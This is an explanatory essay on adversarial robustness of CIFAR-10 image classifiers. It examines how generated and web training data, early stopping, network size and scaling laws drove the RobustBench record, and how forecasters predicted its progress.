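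FID alone doesn't explain the difference in robust accuracy between the two halves of the table. Images generated in ten steps for a requested class had a worse FID than images generated in twenty steps without one (2.48 against 1.96), yet they gave higher robust accuracy. Labels are a likely reason, because when no class was requested, an ordinary classifier had to label each image, and such labels are sometimes wrong.

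### Which explanation fits a bound on every algorithm?

The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues concerns the number of examples a learner receives, and the learner may process them in any way. A procedure that takes 50,000 images, trains a generator on them, draws a billion samples and trains a classifier on those samples is still one algorithm with 50,000 examples. Generated images don't add to that total as new images from the web would. In the Gaussian model with a randomly drawn mean, no generator could help a learner who has too few real examples. This rules out the simplest explanation for why generated images work, that they are more data in the theorem's sense.

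Three other explanations remain, all consistent with the bound. One is that extra samples prevent overfitting. The bound limits what the best possible algorithm can achieve, and standard adversarial training may have been far from the best. Reducing overfitting clearly explains part of the gain, but early stopping also avoids the decline late in training, and generated images added another ten points beyond the best early-stopped result. Adding a million images is also not enough by itself, since images from BigGAN and VDVAE did not stop the decline.

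Rebuffi and colleagues compared DDPM images with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image onto another. Combined with averaging the network's weights during training, CutMix raised the large network's robust accuracy from 57.17% to 60.07% without any generated images. DDPM images alone gave 63.58%, and both together gave 64.20%, less than the sum of the separate gains. For the smaller network, adding CutMix to DDPM images did not improve robust accuracy. The methods' benefits apparently overlap, but CutMix's is smaller. CutMix images stay close to the training images, while DDPM images are about as close to the test images as to the training images.

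Another explanation is that the 50,000 images held information that adversarial training had left unused. A classifier only has to learn which of ten labels belongs to each image, whereas a generator has to model all 3,072 pixel values. The generator may therefore learn regularities that a classifier can ignore and still fit its training set. This explanation is supported by the networks that learned more from a million DDPM images than from the originals, because any information in those images about real photographs had to come from the original training set or the design of the models.

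But unused information can't explain why the generators differed so much. BigGAN, VDVAE and DDPM all trained on the same 50,000 images, but their samples added between one and six points. The difference must come from how the generators were designed and trained. This suggests the remaining explanation, that a generator's built-in assumptions act as prior information.

The mathematics of diffusion models makes this explanation more plausible. A diffusion model that removed noise from its training images optimally would only reproduce those images, so its samples would add nothing. Real models generate new images because their networks fall short of that optimum, and a network's design determines how. If the design suits photographs, the network's errors lead to other plausible photographs, much as the assumption of equal entries suited the mean in the Gaussian example. Prior information of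 this kind can replace data without contradicting the theorem, as thresholding did on MNIST.

The last two explanations work together, since a learner needs assumptions to extract information from a finite set of images. None of the four papers identifies which assumptions matter. An experiment could look for them by changing one feature of a diffusion model's design at a time and training a classifier on the images each version generates.

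Some of the prior information also came from outside CIFAR-10. Researchers used FID to choose generator versions and sampling settings, and FID relies on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. This influence is probably small compared with that of 500,000 web images, but "no external data" is not strictly true.

Whether better algorithms alone stalled on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, as predicted, depends on whether the image generator counts as part of the training method. If it does, the prediction failed badly, because robust accuracy rose from 57% to nearly 71% with the same 50,000 images and the same type of classifier. If the generator's design counts instead as prior information, Schmidt and colleagues had allowed for this in 2018. Either way, a shortage of photographs had not kept robust accuracy at 57%.

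## How much of the leaderboard's rise came from data?

The best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench rose from 44% in 2018 to about 75% in 2026. Every record since 2019 used extra images, but the networks also became larger, trained for longer and used better loss functions. Measuring how much the data contributed requires comparisons in which only the data changed.

### The record by year

The table below gives each year's best AutoAttack accuracy at a budget of 8/255. It leaves out one 2021 network because the leaderboard marks its AutoAttack score of 71.28% as potentially unreliable. The figures up to 2023, and all of the last column except its 2026 entry, come from a copy of the leaderboard in Nicholas Carlini's *Initial Query*, a 2024 test question for language models. The 2020 record comes from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal,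 Qin and colleagues, 2020). The next entries are a network from *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), one by Peng and colleagues (2023) and one called MeanSparse (2024).

The last two results come from papers, not the leaderboard: *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026). WRN-70-16 is a wide residual network with 70 layers and 16 times the basic width. A ViT, or vision transformer, cuts the picture into small patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others.

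| Year | Best result | Network | Extra images | Source | Best without extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | WRN-34-10 | none | Mądry and colleagues | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 from the web | Carmon and colleagues | 53.08% |
| 2020 | 65.88% | WRN-70-16 | from the web | Gowal and colleagues | 57.20% |
| 2021 | 66.58% | WRN-70-16 | from the web | Rebuffi and colleagues | 57.71% |
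| 2022 | 65.79% | WRN-A4 | from outside CIFAR-10 | *Revisiting Residual Networks* | 58.04% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | RaWRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | Peng and colleagues | 57.09% |
| 2024 | 75.28% | MeanSparse WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | MeanSparse | 58.09% |
| 2025 | 74.97% | ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated | Wu and colleagues | – |
| 2026 | 72.03% | ViT-B/2 | 50 million generated | Huang and colleagues | 57.71% |

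The 2024 figure comes from Bunzel's July 2026 snapshot of 98 models dated 2018 to 2024. Their average robust accuracy is only 53.44%. MeanSparse ranks first, with 93.6% standard accuracy.

MeanSparse's 75.28% is probably too high. The method takes a trained network, here the 73.71% network of Bartoldson and colleagues, and replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. The model list that Croce and colleagues distribute with RobustBench gives the result only 73.10%, which is below the unmodified network. The list doesn't explain the lower figure, but a stronger attack is the likely reason, because where the list's figures differ from AutoAttack's, they match the leaderboard's column for the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. For example, the 2021 network left out of the table is listed at 64.20% instead of 71.28%. The MeanSparse version of Peng and colleagues'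 network also scores lower on this list than the original, at 68.94% compared with 71.07%. Replacing small variations with a constant removes the gradient for those values, so MeanSparse may partly hide adversarial examples from AutoAttack.

Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their transformer themselves and report an accuracy of 74.97% in the text and 74.94% in the results table. The network is not in Bunzel's snapshot, since its standard accuracy of 95.76% is higher than that of any model there. But AutoAttack is a suitable test for it, because it is an ordinary adversarially trained network with no added step that could hide gradients. The true record is therefore probably between 73.7% and 75%, about 30 points above the 2018 network.

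The last column shows how far researchers got with only the 50,000 original images. Accuracy rose by 13 points between 2018 and 2020, then by less than one point between 2020 and 2024. Rebuffi and colleagues got a higher result, 60.07%, with CutMix, but it isn't on the leaderboard. Schmidt and colleagues had expected progress on CIFAR-10 to stall if only the algorithms improved. It did stall, but only after accuracy had risen 13 to 16 points above the 2018 result.

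### What early stopping recovered

Much of that early improvement came from ending training sooner. Rice and colleagues found that robust test error on CIFAR-10 rose late in training, and they called this robust overfitting. Training at this stage helps the network fit the attacked training images but makes it worse on new ones. Ordinary networks also fit their training images almost perfectly, but this usually does not make them worse on new images.

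The effect also occurs on datasets other than CIFAR-10. Between the best point and the end of training, robust error rose by 6.6 points on SVHN, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet, where the perturbation budget was 4/255. Neither lowering the learning rate more gradually nor using a larger network prevented the rise, although larger networks were more robust both at their best point and at the end.

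Early stopping keeps the version of the network that performed best during training, which on CIFAR-10 recovers the eight percentage points otherwise lost by the end. A developer can choose that version without looking at the test set. When 1,000 training images were held back to make the choice, a smaller network reached 46.9% robust error, compared with 46.7% for its actual best version.

This result changed how researchers judged several newer training methods. Most of the apparent advance from TRADES, the loss that Carmon and colleagues later used for self-training, came from stopping training early. Its published robust error was 43.4%, but Rice and colleagues found that the error reached 50.6% when training ran to the end. With the same network design and attack, plain adversarial training with early stopping had an error of 42.3%.

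On the leaderboard, their early-stopped network scores 53.42%, nine points more than the 2018 network. The early-stopped network is also twice as wide, but the extra width probably accounts for less than two of those points. When Gowal and colleagues doubled the width of a 34-layer network in 2020, robust accuracy rose from 51.18% to 52.91%.

Rice and colleagues also tried other remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights, covering part of each image, and blending pairs of images. None clearly improved on early stopping, which prevents overfitting late in training but gives the network no new examples to learn from. Only adding the 500,000 web images improved on it, and only when combined with early stopping. Together they reduced the smaller network's robust error from 46.7% to 40.2%.

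### Changing one thing at a time

The 2020 study by Gowal and colleagues is the best source for separating the causes of the leaderboard's rise, because they trained more than 150 robust networks, many of which differed in only one choice. They used early stopping for every network. Their baseline was a WRN-28-10 with plain adversarial training, and they tested each change with and without pseudo-labeled web images. Their attack gives almost the same figures as AutoAttack.

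| Change to the baseline | Original images only | With web images | Gain from the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.61 |
| TRADES loss | 51.91% | 59.45% | 7.54 |
| Swish activation | 51.40% | 59.54% | 8.14 |
| Weight averaging | 52.31% | 59.14% | 6.83 |
| Larger network (WRN-46-20) | 53.24% | 61.14% | 7.90 |
| All four, with a WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% | 8.73 |

An activation is the function a network applies to each internal value. The usual one turns negative values into zero, and Swish is a smooth version of it. Weight averaging means testing a running average of the weights from recent training steps instead of the latest weights. The table gives the best result from several averaging settings.

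No single change to the method added more than 2.8 points, while the web images added about seven to nine points in every row. The runs with web images also used larger batches and twice as many epochs, but these changes can't explain the gain. On the original images alone, larger batches gave 50.60% and doubling the epochs gave 50.16%, both slightly below the baseline.

From the first row to the last, robust accuracy rose by 15.07 points. The images account for 7.61 of those points (50%) if they are counted first and 8.73 (58%) if they are counted last. The share depends on the order because the images and the other improvements help slightly more together than separately. Some of the last row's gain came from a better selection of web images and from giving them more weight in training, which are also improvements in data.

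The images accounted for almost all of the gain in standard accuracy. Adding them to the baseline raised accuracy from 84.85% to 90.93%, while all the other changes together raised it only to 85.29% without the images.

Robust accuracy rose from 57.29% with 200,000 web images to 59.12% with 500,000, then fell to 58.89% with a million, probably because the added images were less relevant to the ten classes.

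### The same images with a different network

Several later networks were trained on the same 50 million generated images, which Wang and colleagues had released. Comparing these networks shows how much changes other than data can still improve robustness.

| Network | Weights | Epochs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 267 million | 2,000 | 70.69% |
| RaWRN-70-16 (Peng and colleagues) | 267 million | 2,000 | 71.07% |
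| ViT-B/2 (Wu and colleagues) | 85 million | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | 302 million | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 (Wu and colleagues) | 85 million | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | 302 million | 10,000 | 74.97% |

Peng and colleagues redesigned the wide residual network for robustness and gained 0.38 points. The smaller transformer gained 0.62 points over the original network with about a third as many weights. Wu and colleagues also used a different optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. To check whether the optimizer explained the gain, they trained a WRN-28-10 with it and got 67.42%, almost the same as the 67.31% Wang and colleagues reported. But they had also retuned the balance between standard and robust accuracy in the loss. With the old setting, the transformer's advantage was only 0.29 points.

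Longer training raised robust accuracy more than changing the type of network did. Going from 2,000 to 10,000 epochs added 2.80 points to the larger transformer, while moving from the smaller transformer to the larger one added 0.86. Together, the changes raised robust accuracy by 4.3 points with no new images.

Huang and colleagues kept the network and the images fixed and used the diffusion model in a second way. While removing noise from a picture, a diffusion model computes internal features that describe what the picture shows. The researchers rewarded the classifier for computing similar features under attack:

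$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}}-\lambda\cdot\cos\big(g(h(x+\delta)),\;h_{\text{diff}}(x_t)\big)$$

Here L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, h(x + δ) stands for the classifier's features on the attacked image, and h_diff(x_t) stands for the diffusion model's features on a slightly noisy copy of the original image. The small network g translates between the two kinds of features, and the cosine measures how closely they agree. The weight λ, set to 1.2, determines how much this agreement counts. The classifier needs the diffusion model only during training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

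Without generated images, this method raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-10 from 55.27% to 57.71%. It raised a WRN-28-10 from 63.35% to 64.09% with one million generated images and from 67.31% to 67.86% with 20 million. With 50 million, it raised a ViT-B/2 from 71.31% to 72.03%. The gain was 2.4 points without generated images, but only 0.5 to 0.8 points with them.

The first of these results supports the view that a diffusion model contains useful information that adversarial training misses, because the model helped without supplying any images. The smaller gains with many images suggest that the features and the images partly convey the same information, though the networks also differed between these tests. In another test, features from a similar network trained to classify noisy images lowered accuracy from 63.35%, the result without any such features, to 62.62%. This suggests that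 the diffusion model's features are useful because it learned to generate images.

### Why data and model size interact

A robust network has to give the right label throughout the box of permitted changes around every training image, not just at the image itself. This takes more capacity than ordinary classification, and more images mean more boxes to fit. A small network eventually can't fit them all, so adding images stops helping. A large network can keep improving with more images, but it soon starts to overfit if it has only 50,000.

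Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they increased the number of generated images from one million to 50 million and trained for longer, their small network rose from 63.35% to 67.17%, a gain of 3.8 points, and their large network rose from 65.54% to 70.69%, a gain of 5.2 points. The large network's advantage therefore grew from 2.2 points to 3.5. These figures are approximate because the two networks' longest runs differed in batch size and number of epochs.

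Transformers seem to depend even more on extra images, perhaps because their design builds in fewer assumptions about images than that of convolutional networks. Wu and colleagues trained a ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of original and generated images. Under a 40-step PGD attack, its robust accuracy was 56.85% with original images only and 73.77% when 90% of the training images were generated. Some of this 17-point difference may come from overfitting, because they tested only the final version of each network.

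The benefit of longer training also depends on the data. With 500,000 web images, Gowal and colleagues found that increasing training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered robust accuracy from 58.41% to 56.98%. With 20 million generated images, Wang and colleagues' small network was still improving slightly after 2,000 epochs. The 10,000-epoch run behind the 74.97% result would probably have helped little without the generated images.

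### A range for the share due to data

Because of these interactions, no single percentage is correct, but the experiments suggest a range. The low estimate comes from a comparison that keeps the network and the number of epochs fixed and allows early stopping both with and without extra data. There, 50 million generated images raised Wang and colleagues' small network from 54.37% to 64.53%. That 10-point gain is a third of the leaderboard's 30-point rise.

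The high estimate credits data with every point above the best result without extra images, which is 58.09% on the leaderboard, or 60.07% with CutMix. The record is between 14 and 17 points higher, depending on which figures one uses, so data would account for roughly half of the rise. This estimate includes the gains from larger networks and longer training that appear only when images are plentiful. It may be too high, because nobody has reported how today's best networks would do on the original images with equally careful tuning.

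Extra data therefore explains between a third and slightly more than half of the rise. Comparing accuracy at the end of training would give a larger share, because the small network's final accuracy rose by 19 points with extra data, from 45.29% to 64.51%. But early stopping recovers nine of those points without any extra images, so those nine are not evidence that robust learning needs more data.

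## How did forecasters expect the leaderboard to move?

Schmidt and colleagues gave no dates or scores, so their argument alone wasn't enough to predict the top score on the leaderboard in a given year. In the summer of 2021, when the record was 66.58%, participants in a forecasting contest expected it to reach about 70% by the following June, but it didn't change.

### The contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote about the contest that August in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021). His group had commissioned six questions, two about the geopolitics of AI and four about future capabilities. The forecasters took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Each capability question asked for the best result on one benchmark on June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025:

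- MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions;
- MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects, from high school to professional level;
- Something Something v2, a test of recognizing actions in short videos;
- CIFAR-10 under attack, measured by robust accuracy.

Forecasters gave a probability distribution over possible scores instead of a single number. Platforms like Hypermind typically pay according to a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected reward to forecasters who report what they really believe. The logarithmic score is a common example. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that the record will pass 68%, but reports a probability p. The expected score is

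$$0.7\ln p + 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

which is highest at p = 0.7, so exaggerating or hedging lowers the expected payment.

The payments were small, averaging about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 per date. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for 60 to 70 participants, spread over the four dates with more for the later ones. Hypermind's software also limited how wide some distributions could be, so the published ranges may understate how unsure the forecasters were.

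For MATH and MMLU, the organizers counted the highest accuracy that a paper or a company's official channel had reported by June 30, even if outsiders couldn't use the model (rules quoted in Steinhardt, 2022, *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*). The CIFAR-10 question evidently allowed extra training data, because its official 2022 result of 66.6% matches the accuracy of the network that Rebuffi and colleagues trained with web images. The best network trained without outside images had reached only 66.1%.

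### The first results

The table compares the forecasters' combined estimates for June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Expected | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Robustness was the only benchmark where results fell short of the forecast. The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the result. The robustness result was toward the low end of their distribution, but they had given scores that low a reasonable probability.

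The forecasters missed by 3.8 points, which was the entire gain they had expected. Rebuffi and colleagues had published their network in March 2021, months before the contest, and it still held the record when the question closed, so a forecast of no change would have been right.

The forecast is close to an extrapolation of the record's average rise between 2019 and 2021, about 3.5 points a year. But most of that rise came in 2020, and the 2021 record was only 0.7 points above the previous one. A forecaster who expected the slowdown to continue would have predicted about 67%.

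One participant in a later round, commenting on Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), recalled that Hypermind displayed the current record next to each question. The participant suspected that this led poorly informed forecasters to guess too low. This could help explain the misses on MATH and MMLU, but not the miss on robustness, where forecasts closer to the current record would have been more accurate.

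The contest rightly left out the 2021 network whose AutoAttack score RobustBench marks as potentially unreliable. That network scored 71.28%, slightly more than the forecasters expected, so counting it would have turned their overestimate of progress on robustness into a slight underestimate.

Chance mattered even more for MATH. Google published the 50.3% result, from its language model Minerva, on the day the question closed. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, the best score before Minerva was about 7%. If the question had closed one day earlier, MATH would also have fallen short of its forecast, by almost six points.

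### The later years

Steinhardt's 2023 review scored only the forecasts for MATH and MMLU. The robustness forecasts can be roughly checked by extending the pace that forecasters expected in the first year, although nobody actually made this longer prediction and forecasters could have expected progress to speed up or slow down. A gain of 3.8 points a year from 66.6% would give about 74% in June 2023 and 82% in June 2025. The actual record was at most 71.07% in June 2023 and between 73.7% and 75.3% in June 2025.

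A forecast of no progress would have been exactly right for 2022 but seven to nine points too low by 2025. Assuming the steady pace would have given a 2025 forecast six to eight points too high. The actual rise averaged about two points a year but came in jumps.

The record did not pass the 70.4% expected for June 2022 until 2023, at least six months late, when Wang and colleagues trained on images from a better diffusion model. The timing fits the view that new sources of training images drive robust accuracy, although Wang and colleagues also trained their network for a long time. Forecasters cannot tell from a trend line through past scores when such a source will appear.

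The second round of forecasts also gives some idea of how good the Hypermind participants were at predicting AI. They updated their forecasts in August 2022, after seeing how badly the first ones had done. The MATH result for June 2023 then fell within their range, but the MMLU result was again far above it. Steinhardt ranked them last of five, behind:

- the forecasting site Metaculus;
- his own predictions, roughly level with Metaculus;
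- AI experts in a separate forecasting tournament;
- generalists with strong track records in the same tournament.

The ranking is tentative because it rests on two benchmarks and because the tournament's questions were about 2024, so Steinhardt could judge its participants only against newer forecasts. Still, the Hypermind figure for robustness is best treated as one modestly paid group's estimate, not as the view of experts in adversarial training.

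Progress on MATH also surprised better-paid specialists. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, around $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. The result in June 2022 was already near the 75th percentile of that forecast. Steinhardt's reviews include no comparable specialist forecast for robustness, so they don't show whether experts would have foreseen the flat year.

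### Did the forecasters reason about data?

Eli Lifland, a member of Samotsvety, also took part in the Hypermind contest and finished 70th of 146 forecasters in the 2022 round. Lifland's *Personal Forecasting Retrospective* (2022) analyzes the two large misses, on MATH and MMLU, but not the robustness question. It gives two general reasons for the underestimates. Many researchers began working on language models after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and they found easy improvements. Lifland also gave too little weight to how quickly models had improved on earlier language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, for example, models passed human performance in about a year and a half.

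Both reasons concern the pace of research, not how much data a task requires. Lifland wrote that a different AI tournament, on Metaculus, seemed to test mostly the skill of turning past trends into probability distributions. The same approach suited the robustness question, because forecasters had to predict a score on a given date and could see past scores on the leaderboard.

Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 show what a more detailed method looks like. In an hour-long exercise, his research group listed ways to improve on Minerva's 50.3% and estimated what each might add:

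| Possible improvement on MATH | Estimated gain in points |
|---|---|
| A better way to choose among many generated answers | 8 |
| More training on mathematical text | 5 |
| A better-trained underlying model | 4 |
| Better prompting to reason step by step | 3 to 5 |

They also concluded that Minerva's training data probably already included most of the mathematical writing that was easy to find online. Steinhardt combined this list with past rates of progress and other people's forecasts to reach a median of 73%. The actual result was 69.6%, well within his range.

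The individual estimates were less accurate than the total. The largest item on the list added nothing to the official result. A new model did gain about ten points from a better way of choosing answers, but it had trained on data that the rules excluded. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt also acknowledges estimating the benefit of larger models without accounting for the extra training data that developers usually add with them.

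A similar exercise for CIFAR-10 in 2021 would have started with the supply of images. Tiny Images had few relevant photographs left, and in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments the best result with generated images was still three points below the best with web images. From these facts, a forecaster could reasonably have expected little progress until image generators improved, and then a jump, but would have had trouble predicting when it would come.

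The contest therefore measures how well people predicted a score, not whether robust learning needs more data. A shortage of useful images could explain a year without progress, but a lack of new training methods or computing power could explain it equally well. If the record had reached 70.4% on time, that wouldn't have counted against the theory, because the question allowed extra images.

### Does the miss show that safety research lags?

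Steinhardt found the pattern somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI's capabilities were advancing quickly and its safety properties slowly. The idea spread beyond machine learning to the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, which reported that AI was advancing faster than forecasters had expected and safety more slowly, according to the entry on *Jacob Steinhardt* in an online archive of the blog.

The contest is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Only one of its four benchmarks concerned safety, and that one measures resistance to one kind of attack on very small images. It doesn't measure, for example, whether a language model follows its developers' instructions. The contrast with capabilities also depends heavily on MATH, where one day determined whether progress fell short of the forecasts or far exceeded them.

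The benchmarks were also at different stages. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* notes that scores on a new benchmark often jump at first and then rise more slowly. MATH was only a few months old when the contest opened, and its best score was 6.9%. Researchers had been working on robust CIFAR-10 classifiers for years, and the leaderboard's largest yearly gain, more than 15 points, had come in 2019. Even if researchers had put equal effort into both, scores on MATH would probably have risen faster.

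The two benchmarks received far from equal effort, however. MMLU improved mainly because companies built better general-purpose language models, and the 2023 record came from GPT-4 without any special training for the test. Larger language models don't improve the image classifiers on RobustBench, which need their own adversarial training. This difference supports a narrower version of Steinhardt's worry, that if commercial progress doesn't improve a safety property as a side effect, progress on it depends on researchers who work on it directly. Testing whether such properties generally lag would require forecasts for many of them and for capability benchmarks of similar age.

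## Where did the gains level off, and why?

The record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 73.71% in 2024 and has risen by little more than a percentage point since. Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who set that record, also made the most thorough attempt to explain the slow progress. They used 238 training runs to measure how robustness depends on network size and on the number and quality of generated images. Their results imply that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, regardless of how much data and computing power is used. They also found that people misread many of the attacked images that fooled their best network.

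### A formula for robust loss

The team trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. The images came from three generators, including the EDM model that Wang and colleagues had used. The team varied EDM's step count to get seven sets of images, with FIDs from 35.54 (poor) to 1.65 (very good). Each network saw almost every image only once, so the results show the benefit of new images rather than repeated training.

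For each run, they attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with 40 steps of PGD and computed the TRADES loss, which combines errors on unmodified images with changes in the network's answer under attack. They then fitted a formula that gives this loss for a network with N weights trained on D images:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

The left term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and it shrinks toward zero as the network grows. The middle term does the same for the limited number of images. E′ is what remains with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images, so it sets the ceiling on accuracy. Both B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the images. With the fitted values, the formula becomes

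$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

Because the exponents 0.24 and 0.23 are small, doubling the number of weights removes only about 15% of the left term, and doubling the number of images removes about 15% of the middle one. Worse images raise the floor, from 0.56 at an FID of 1.65 to 0.67 at an FID of 6.79. They also reduce the benefit of adding more images, because the exponent −0.28 makes the middle term smaller.

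Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main constants to 40 runs with the best images and the two quality exponents to runs with three other sets of images. The formula then closely matched the losses on two held-out sets, with FIDs of 1.76 and 14.26. This is a fair test for images of ordinary or poor quality but a weaker one for images better than any generator can make, since 1.76 lies between values already used in the fit and 14.26 is worse than those values. The formula fitted the worst images badly, so the team tried a more complicated one that covered all seven sets.

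To turn losses into accuracies, they fitted a straight line to the results of their networks:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

With an FID of zero and no limit on N or D, the loss is 0.48 and the accuracy is 89.8%, hence the predicted ceiling near 90%. This ceiling is for accuracy under PGD, which is about one point higher than under AutoAttack for these networks.

The ceiling is less certain than the close fit suggests. The team's more complicated formula has a loss floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which corresponds to 86.8% accuracy on the same line. The line can't be exactly right, because it predicts accuracy above 100% for losses below 0.34. The networks used to fit the line had losses much higher than 0.48, so the ceiling depends on extending both the formula and the line well beyond the data.

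### How much would more of the same achieve?

A developer with a fixed amount of computing has to choose between a larger network and more images. The cost of adversarial training in this setup is close to

$$\text{operations}\approx 7822\,N D$$

where an operation is one addition or multiplication. Most of the large constant comes from the attack. Each training image costs as much as 27 ordinary passes through the network: 21 to build the attacked image, two to compute the loss and four to work out the update. A single pass takes about 290 operations per weight, because a convolutional network applies each weight at many places in the picture.

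The network size that minimizes the loss for a given amount of computing grows as computing to the power 0.48, and the best number of images grows as computing to the power 0.52. Both should increase roughly tenfold with a hundred times as much computing. Researchers had found nearly the same balance for ordinary language models. The balance changed with the poorest images, and a simpler version of the analysis suggested using most additional computing for a larger network.

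By this standard, the large network of Wang and colleagues was too big for the number of images it saw. With the same amount of computing, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third the size on about three times as many images. It scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. They noted that training smaller networks on more data agrees with the 2018 argument of Schmidt and colleagues about sample complexity. They trained their record network, which has 366 million weights, on the original images plus 300 million different generated ones. Counting repeats, it processed 500 million images, which took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations.

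The formula gives 73.6% for a run of this size with the best generator's images. After adjusting for the one-point difference between the two attacks, the network scored about a point higher. One in eight of its training images was an original CIFAR-10 photograph, which may explain the higher score.

The table extends the calculation to larger budgets, with the best split between network size and number of images in every row.

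| Operations | Best generated images (FID 1.65) | Perfect images (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²³ | 78% | 83% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above the floor by about a quarter. In the middle column, the first tenfold increase above 10²¹ adds about 2.5 points, the second adds about 2, and the third adds less than 1.5.

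Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is about 700 million times the computing used in the record run, and it would take 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024 about 3,000 years. Scaling the number of images as computing to the power 0.52 multiplies the record run's 500 million by about 40,000, giving 20 trillion. The constants fitted for perfect images give 45 trillion images and a network of nearly 3 trillion weights.

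The published constants are given to only two digits, and the extrapolation covers so many orders of magnitude that a small change in an exponent can double the estimate. Still, any figure in the tens of trillions is hundreds of millions of times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Schmidt and colleagues said in 2018 that robust learning needs more data, and if this extrapolation holds, it needs far more than anyone could collect or usefully generate.

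### More computing power without more data

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had reached an even more pessimistic conclusion a few months earlier. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the size of the network, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training. Some networks also trained on a million DDPM images. For each level of computing, they took the best AutoAttack accuracy any network had reached, and fitted

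$$\text{accuracy}=C\times(\text{operations})^{0.01}$$

A tenfold increase in computing then multiplies accuracy by only 1.023. A network at 60% would rise to 61.4%.

The 2024 record soon exceeded this forecast. It took roughly 35 times as much computing as the largest setup of Debenedetti and colleagues, whose best network scored 60.14%. Their formula would have predicted about 62% for that much computing, but the record was 73.71%. The main reason for the gap is that they never used more than a million generated images, and those came from an older generator. They did find that accuracy rose faster with computing when they added the images, and they recommended that future work look for better ways to generate and use extra data. Adding the images also made the choice of loss matter less and the size of the network matter more.

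Robust accuracy also depends heavily on details that papers don't record. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce the 63.58% that DeepMind's researchers had reported for a large network trained with a million DDPM images, but got 59.92% even after carefully checking the code and settings. This 3.7-point gap between two versions of the same method is larger than the 2.6-point improvement from the 2023 record (71.07%) to the 2024 record (73.71%).

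In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found slow returns in a very different setting. They tested 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against distortions such as colored masks, noise and changes of style. Ten times as much training data lowered the average success rate of these attacks by about 3 percentage points, while ten times as many weights lowered it by about 13. Models trained on carefully selected images often did better than models trained on far more unselected ones. These results are only loosely comparable to those on CIFAR-10, because the attacks had no fixed budget and did not use the models' gradients. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, which makes the effects of data and size hard to separate.

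### What people see in the attacked images

A ceiling below 100% could result from a flaw in the formula or from attacked images that are impossible to classify. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research group looked at every attacked image without a time limit, chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. Later they did the same with the unmodified versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, was a fourth rater for the attacked versions.

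On average, the three people chose the original label for about 64% of the attacked images. GPT-4 did so for 44%. If the people would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be

$$\frac{7371+0.637\times 2629}{10000}\approx 90.46\%$$

The team then counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 were invalid adversarial images, meaning they no longer showed the object they were labeled as. In 39% of these, most raters made the same wrong choice as the network. For example, the attack had turned a horse into a recognizable dog without changing any pixel value by more than 8 out of 255. In the others, the raters could not make out a clear object.

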